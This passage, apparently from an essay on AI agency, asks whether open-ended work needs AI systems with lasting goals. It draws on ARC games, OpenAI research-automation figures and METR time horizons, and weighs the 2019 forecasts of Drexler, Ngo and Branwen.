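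State and goals are also hard to separate completely, because a record of someone's thinking includes her plans. If Astra's reasoning included "extend this arm, then turn the hub", keeping that reasoning would also keep a small goal for the next few moves, though the goal would expire when the game ended. A system can keep a lot of information for years without having any goals, as a library does. It is less plausible that a system could pursue a goal for years without keeping any information, and Bengio and colleagues themselves argue that pursuing a goal requires some persistent state to keep track of it.

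This is awkward for the Scientist AI, which is supposed to treat every question as if it were the first. A scaffold could include the full history in each question, but its designers say that feeding a predictor's own outputs back to it is how one would turn it into an agent. If other long tasks resemble these games, a predictor that never builds on its earlier reasoning will do worse at them. Its users can accept the worse performance, or keep the reasoning in the scaffold and monitor the scaffold closely.

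Working out the goal of a game is different from having a goal of one's own. The games' designers decided what counts as winning, and Astra discovered it, much as a new employee learns what her manager cares about without being told. This ability is still valuable in a service, because clients rarely say everything they want. It also weakens Jaeger's claim that only a system with needs can work out what the problem is, but doesn't refute it, because the games have fixed rules and goals. In Savage's terms, they are small worlds whose rules the player doesn't know. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

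### From hours to years

Research is a better test of open-ended work, and AI companies now use agents for much of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

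That pattern doesn't suggest that a lack of lasting goals holds the agents back. Monitoring, like the clinic translator's job, has no natural end, and the agents are good at it, perhaps because each check is short and the researchers' aim stays the same. The agents often get serving code wrong, even though it is a well-defined job. But the researchers chose the tasks, so we can't tell from the figures how agents would do if they had to set the direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

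The evaluator METR measures how long a task AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in just under two years.

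A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long a system keeps a goal. An AI may finish the same work in an afternoon. The horizon still gives some idea of how large the pieces of a project can be.

Suppose a project would take one person 2,000 hours, and a manager divides it into 74 pieces of about 27 hours each. If the AI has an even chance of completing each piece, it has almost no chance of getting all 74 right on the first attempt, since $0.5^{74}$ is less than one in a billion billion. But if someone can reliably check each piece and have the AI try again, the project takes about 148 attempts on average, and the AI never needs a goal that lasts longer than one piece.

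This calculation is generous to the AI because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, although a model may keep making the same mistake. It also assumes that the project can be divided neatly into parts and that the checker is right. Mathematicians can use Lean as the checker, but a historian who asks for a new interpretation of a revolution has no such checker. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but performance on those tasks is harder to measure.

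Separate services still need something to keep them working toward the same aim, and a written record can do this. Suppose a laboratory employs a different researcher every day. Each one reads the notebook, does a day's work, records the results and leaves for good. No researcher has a goal that lasts beyond the day, but the laboratory can still spend ten years looking for a vaccine that needs no refrigeration, because that aim is written on the notebook's first page. If the evidence turns against one approach, that day's researcher can record why, and the next can try another.

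The laboratory as a whole selects actions over time to bring about an outcome, so it is an agent in the broad sense. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could do open-ended work without a lasting goal somewhere in the arrangement. But the goal can be in a notebook, a scaffold or a funder's mind, and no individual service needs to have it. The goal also doesn't have to be the laboratory's own, since the funder wrote the first page and can rewrite it if vaccines are no longer needed.

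The arrangement would work poorly if the first page had to change often, in ways the funder couldn't foresee or judge. Chai and Railton point out that fixed responses work well when circumstances recur but make an agent less flexible when circumstances change, which may be why natural agents revise even their final goals. A funder who reviewed the work every month could supply some of that flexibility. But she would slow the work down if it moved too fast for monthly reviews or became too difficult for her to follow.

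### The 2019 forecasts and the record

In 2019, Drexler and Ngo tried to predict how AI would develop. Branwen had already argued that tools would turn into agents. So far, none of the three has clearly been more accurate than the others.

| What happened | Which forecast it favours |
|---|---|
| Broad models arrived before a comprehensive set of narrow services | Ngo's, that systems trained as wholes would beat separate modules |
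| Companies sell those models as services | Drexler's |
| The models increasingly run as agents | Branwen's and Ngo's |
| People give those agents their goals | Drexler's, though Branwen's economic argument predicts it too |
| AI speeds up AI research by doing tasks that researchers hand out | Drexler's, that improvement doesn't need an agent that rewrites itself |

Drexler's clearest mistake was expecting specialised systems to come before general ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a single model for software engineering, science, browsing and professional work, tasks that in 2019 would have sounded like separate services.

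The way companies sell these models fits his picture much better. OpenAI offers Astra through ChatGPT subscriptions, its API, and Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms, and customers use it for whatever they need. This supports his picture only modestly, though, because a company can rent out an agent as easily as a tool.

Customers do pay for AI that acts, as Branwen forecast, and this was the point he cared about most. In OpenAI's November figures, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some use up to $23,000 worth. People could hardly keep that much AI busy if they had to approve every step. Drexler allowed for agents among his services, so their spread doesn't refute his model, but he didn't expect them to become the usual way of using general AI.

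It is harder to judge whether Drexler or Branwen was right about how AI would learn, because OpenAI attributes Astra to both training on text, which supports Drexler's view, and reinforcement learning, which supports Branwen's.

Ngo's boldest forecast was that the first strongly superhuman AGI would be an agent with open-ended goals. This remains unresolved, because systems that outdo mathematicians at proofs are not superhuman at everything. But so far, the most striking superhuman results have come from systems with a tightly bounded goal, which is to prove a given statement and then stop.
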